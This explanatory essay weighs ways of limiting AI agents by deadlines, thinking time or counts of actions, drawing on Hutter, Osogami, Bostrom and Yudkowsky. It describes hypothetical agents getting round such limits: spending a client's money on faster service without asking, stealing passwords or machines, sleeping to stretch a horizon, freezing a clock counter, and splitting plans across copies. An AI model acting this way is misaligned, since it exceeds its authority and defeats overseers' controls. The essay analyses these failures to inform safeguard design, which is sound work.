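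Theory does not settle which unit to use. Hutter's model measures a lifetime in cycles, and a cycle could last a microsecond or a year. Discounting does not settle it either, because someone still has to choose the time scale of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Hutter describes a way to avoid that choice by letting the horizon depend on the agent's age. If the reward in cycle k has a weight of 1/k², an agent in cycle 100 looks about 100 cycles ahead, and an agent in cycle 10,000 about 10,000. Hutter sees some appeal in this, since people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. The safeguard would weaken over time, because an agent that had run for a year would plan about a year ahead.

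An agent's speed matters only relative to its surroundings. Hutter (2012) observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that speeding up both equally has no effect unless it is measured against an outside clock. Speeding up the agent alone gives it more time to think about each thing it observes, but fewer observations per hour of thought. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, though there may be a limit to how much any agent can do with little information.

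### What fits into eight hours of clock time

Suppose an agent has a wall-clock deadline of eight hours, thinks at 50 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. Each copy gets 8 × 50 = 400 hours of thought, so together they get four million hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is a year's work for 2,000 people.

But no copy thinks for more than 400 hours, or just under 17 days. The run is more like a large organisation working around the clock for 17 days than one scholar working for 456 years. The copies can search 10,000 servers at the same time for a forgotten password. They cannot meet the deadline on a problem that needs 500 hours of reasoning where each step depends on the last, and adding more copies would not help. Hutter draws a similar distinction for a society of software minds. Adding members does not make any of them think faster, though a larger society may produce more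 inventions per hour.

Current models can write text more than 50 times as fast as people read it. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 34,000 words a minute, or 170 times a reading speed of 200 words a minute. The standard speed is about 12 times reading speed. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that GPT-6 Astra has a similar mode, up to eight times as fast as its standard one.

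Agents can write quickly, but METR finds that they are typically only several times faster than humans on whole tasks. It is easier to imagine 10,000 copies running at once. If 100 million customers each used a company's model for ten minutes a day, about 700,000 sessions would be running at any moment. But those sessions would be working for different people, and an agent would need permission or stolen access to direct 10,000 of them.

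A faster service lets an agent think more before a wall-clock deadline, even if its goal stays the same. In one hour, GPT-5.6 Sol can write about 190,000 tokens at standard speed and 2.7 million at top speed. An agent could also speed itself up. Suppose the translating agent could switch to a service eight times as fast, and the switch took one minute. If its work consisted only of writing, switching would let it get more done whenever more than about 69 seconds remained. It could do this by spending its client's money without asking, and wouldn't have to break into anything.

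### One mind or many copies

The disaster in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book centers on a 16-hour run in which a company has Sable, a fictional AI system, work on hard mathematical problems using 200,000 graphics processors (the chips that run most AI models) in parallel. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's arithmetic. Each processor produces 100 units of thought a second, or over a trillion in total across the run. If a unit is worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to think that much.

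A hundred words a second is only 30 times 200 words a minute, so each processor in this scenario does 20 days of thinking. The rest comes from the number of processors. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable assigns roughly 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and the rest to gaining knowledge and improving how it thinks. If each line occupies one processor, less than 7% of the processors work on the task the company set.

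In the book, the processors share memories and whatever they learn, so Sable is a single mind that gets better as it spreads over more machines. AI in Context's video retelling used many separate copies instead, because present systems work that way. Each separate copy can naturally be said to have thought for 20 days, but for a single mind, both 20 days and 14,000 years are defensible measures of how long it has thought. A designer who sets the horizon as a limit on "thinking time" has to choose between them.

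### Waiting for the world

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about a software copy of a human brain running 10,000 times as fast as the original. The copy could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem to move so slowly that, according to Bostrom, the copy could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a one-metre drop would seem to last only about an hour and a quarter. At a million times human speed, a copy could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

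A laundry robot with such a mind and a ten-minute horizon would have ten weeks of thinking time. Its arms would not fold any faster, and if it needed something from a shop across town, it would spend most of those ten weeks waiting. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, mentions a similar objection from Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly thinks faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back.

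Engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If a plan spends a share w of its time waiting on the world, and the agent does the rest v times as fast, the whole plan goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/v)

When w is a tenth, the plan can go at most ten times faster, however fast the system thinks. The table applies the formula to a plan that would take 40 hours at human speed.

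| Share spent waiting | 8 times human speed | 50 times human speed | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 hours 21 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10% | 8 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 43 minutes | 4 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours 30 minutes | 20 hours 24 minutes | 20 hours |

If the waiting in a plan adds up to four hours, a clock-time deadline of less than four hours rules the plan out, however fast the agent is. This is the main advantage of counting clock time.

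Waiting for physical processes also weakens the most extreme forecasts about speed. Hutter describes an argument, which he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, that computing speed doubles about every two years and, if AI systems did the research, would double after every two years of their own thinking time. The first doubling would take two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months, so an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. Hutter thinks physics will probably prevent this. Factories would slow it down much earlier, since if every doubling also needed six months to make the new chips, the same four years would bring only two doublings.

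However, an agent can choose its plans, and a faster agent has more reason to prefer plans with little waiting, such as stealing passwords, over plans with more, such as building factories. It may also be able to avoid some of the waiting by thinking. A short story by Yudkowsky illustrates this with an exceptionally intelligent humanity in place of the AI system. Aliens send pictures by making stars flicker, one bit a second. Each picture takes about six weeks to arrive, and ten years pass before the next. During the waits, physicists work out the laws of the aliens' universe from very few pictures.

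The humans get access to the aliens' computer network and then build tiny machines much as in Yudkowsky's protein scenario, with laboratory orders and an unsuspecting helper. This takes half a billion human years, or three alien days, so the humans live about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens.

Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how much a fast and clever mind could learn from a few observations. As fiction, it is evidence only of what he finds plausible. But even in a story designed to make speed look powerful, the plan takes three days, and an agent with a horizon of one alien day would have had no reason to pursue it.

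### When the agent's own thinking is the clock

A one-day horizon looks much stricter in thinking time than in clock time. An AI that thinks at 50 times human speed completes a day of thinking in about 29 minutes of clock time. Faster hardware reduces the clock time but leaves the amount of thought the same, so an upgrade cannot lengthen the horizon.

If the horizon is counted in thinking time, an agent running at a tenth of human speed stretches a one-day horizon to ten days of clock time, and an agent that pauses can stretch it indefinitely. Carlsmith reports a warning from Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, that an AI system might find ways to stop and start its internal clock. It might not need to tamper with anything, since many programs sleep while they wait for a reply. An agent that slept through the 24-hour wait in the Beanstalk theft could have carried out the theft in a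 few minutes of thinking time. Delays on large transfers and new accounts, which work well against a clock-time horizon, would therefore do nothing against such an agent. Even industrial growth would be possible, since an agent that woke for one hour a year could supervise factories for 24 years before its one-day horizon ran out.

Running more copies weakens the limit further, because each copy adds thinking without using any other copy's time. The table compares several horizons for 10,000 copies.

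| Horizon | Time outside | Thought per copy | Total thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours of clock time, 50 times human speed | 8 hours | 400 hours | 456 years |
| 24 hours of thought per copy, 50 times human speed | 29 minutes | 24 hours | 27 years |
| 24 hours of thought per copy, a tenth of human speed | 10 days | 24 hours | 27 years |
| 24 hours of thought shared by all copies, 50 times human speed | 0.17 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 24 hours |
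| 100 actions per copy | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Suppose the translating agent's goal covers only the first 60 hours of thought, added up over all its copies, as in the fourth row. At 10 pages an hour, it will translate 600 pages whether it runs on one computer or a thousand. More computers would only make it finish sooner, so it has no reason to steal them. It still has a reason to take anything that makes an hour of thought more productive, such as somebody else's finished translations.

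It is hard to decide whose thinking should count toward the agent's allowance. The agent could hire human translators, pay for another company's AI model or write an ordinary program, and none of these would count unless the designer had thought to include them. Osogami gives related reasons why regulators should not rely on the amount of computation an agent does while running. Several parties may run the same agent in parallel without knowing about one another. An agent may store its conclusions for another to pick up later, so nobody can tell where one run ends and the next begins. An agent that trains itself on the results of a long search may also reach the same answer in a single step afterwards.

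### Twenty actions and then a person

Osogami proposes that regulators limit the number of actions instead. Under the simplest version of this rule, an agent may take up to T actions in a row on its own once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. If long experience had shown 19 actions in a row to be safe, a regulator could permit 20. An agent that had not finished after 20 actions could consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Osogami intends the rule to slow the spread of AI autonomy.

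Limiting the number of actions an agent can take is attractive because actions are easy to observe, whereas nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list everything that might lead to a catastrophe. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent may take, how they count them, what limit they propose, and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe. The agent could keep its own count and stop at the limit.

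The developer also has to decide what counts as an action. Osogami suggests that individual tokens and internal reasoning may be too minor to count, and that the limit could cover only steps with tangible effects, such as calling another program or interacting with a person or a machine. The agent could then think or wait for any length of time between actions. Copies are less of a loophole than under a limit on thinking time, because Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together. Ten agents with a joint limit of 20 could not carry out a plan of 200 actions by taking 20 each. Osogami has no solution for agents that work together by chance.

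The rule assumes that one more action adds only a little risk. Suppose a break-in takes 12 actions, and the last one unlocks the account. Every sequence of 11 actions would look harmless, and the first theft could come as soon as the limit rose to 12. Testing every sequence is also impossible, because 100 permitted actions can form 10²⁰ different sequences of ten. Any evidence has to come from a tiny sample of them.

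A more basic problem with counting actions is that a single action can have enormous effects. Releasing the Slammer worm took one action, and a single transaction emptied Beanstalk. A limit on actions also gives an agent a reason to do more with each one, for example by writing a program that contacts a thousand servers when contacting them one by one would exceed the limit.

Osogami argues that developers should permit only actions that are harmless on their own under normal conditions, and that an agent is not ready for use if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to check. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude any agent that can write and run whatever code it likes, as many programming agents now can, but a looser reading would let a developer count "run this program" as one harmless action. The same problem arises in training that rewards one step at a time, because someone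 has to decide how much counts as a step.

A limit on actions doesn't change an agent's goals, just as switching it off every evening wouldn't. An agent with long-term goals could therefore use each permitted run of 20 actions for the next part of a long plan. Osogami suggests that developers could build the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent either finishes within the limit or shuts down, which would make the limit a planning horizon.

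A designer can combine all three measures. The translating agent could have a deadline of eight hours, 80 hours of thinking time shared among its copies and a limit of 20 outside actions, with the goal ending as soon as any of these ran out. Eight copies working at human speed could translate 600 pages within these limits. The deadline would rule out plans that need long waits, and 10,000 copies working at the same speed would use up the 80 hours of thinking time in 29 seconds. A single very large action could still fit within all three limits, so the designer would also have to restrict what each action can do.

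### Clocks that may be wrong

All of this assumes that the agent knows how much time has passed. Suppose the translating agent has a deadline of six hours, and its clock reads six hours and one minute. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the clock is an hour fast, continuing is worth about a tenth of a page on average. Stopping is worth nothing, so the agent continues. It also has a reason to keep any machines it has taken, in case the deadline hasn't passed.

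A separate reward for shutting down by the deadline reverses this. Suppose that reward is 600,000 points, the agent can earn up to 100 points an hour from translation, and its clock's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one minute. Each extra minute of work earns at most 1.7 points but adds to the risk of losing 600,000. The best plan is to shut down about five minutes early, which loses at most eight pages. If the standard deviation were an hour, the agent would stop almost four hours early and might lose nearly 400 pages, so it would have a real motive to get a better clock.

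Such an agent would gain nothing by turning the clock back if its goal refers to real time, because it could then miss the shutdown reward. But if the goal refers to the reading on a counter, an agent that freezes the counter at five hours can go on translating forever and collect points for every page. Training may not determine which goal a system learns, because both lead to the same behaviour as long as the counter has always been right. Developers could make some clocks wrong during training and score the agent by the true time, but they could not cover every way a clock might fail.

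An agent with a plain deadline and no shutdown reward also has less reason to protect its clock, because a slow clock only makes it work longer than it needed to. Someone who wanted to keep the agent running, such as a thief using it to break into computers, could set the clock back, and the agent would have little reason to object.

Wall-clock time is the easiest to protect, because an agent can compare its clock with radio signals, other computers and the people around it. Thinking time has no such outside reference. The best record is probably the bill from the company whose machines the agent runs on, which is complete only if the agent has not started copies elsewhere.
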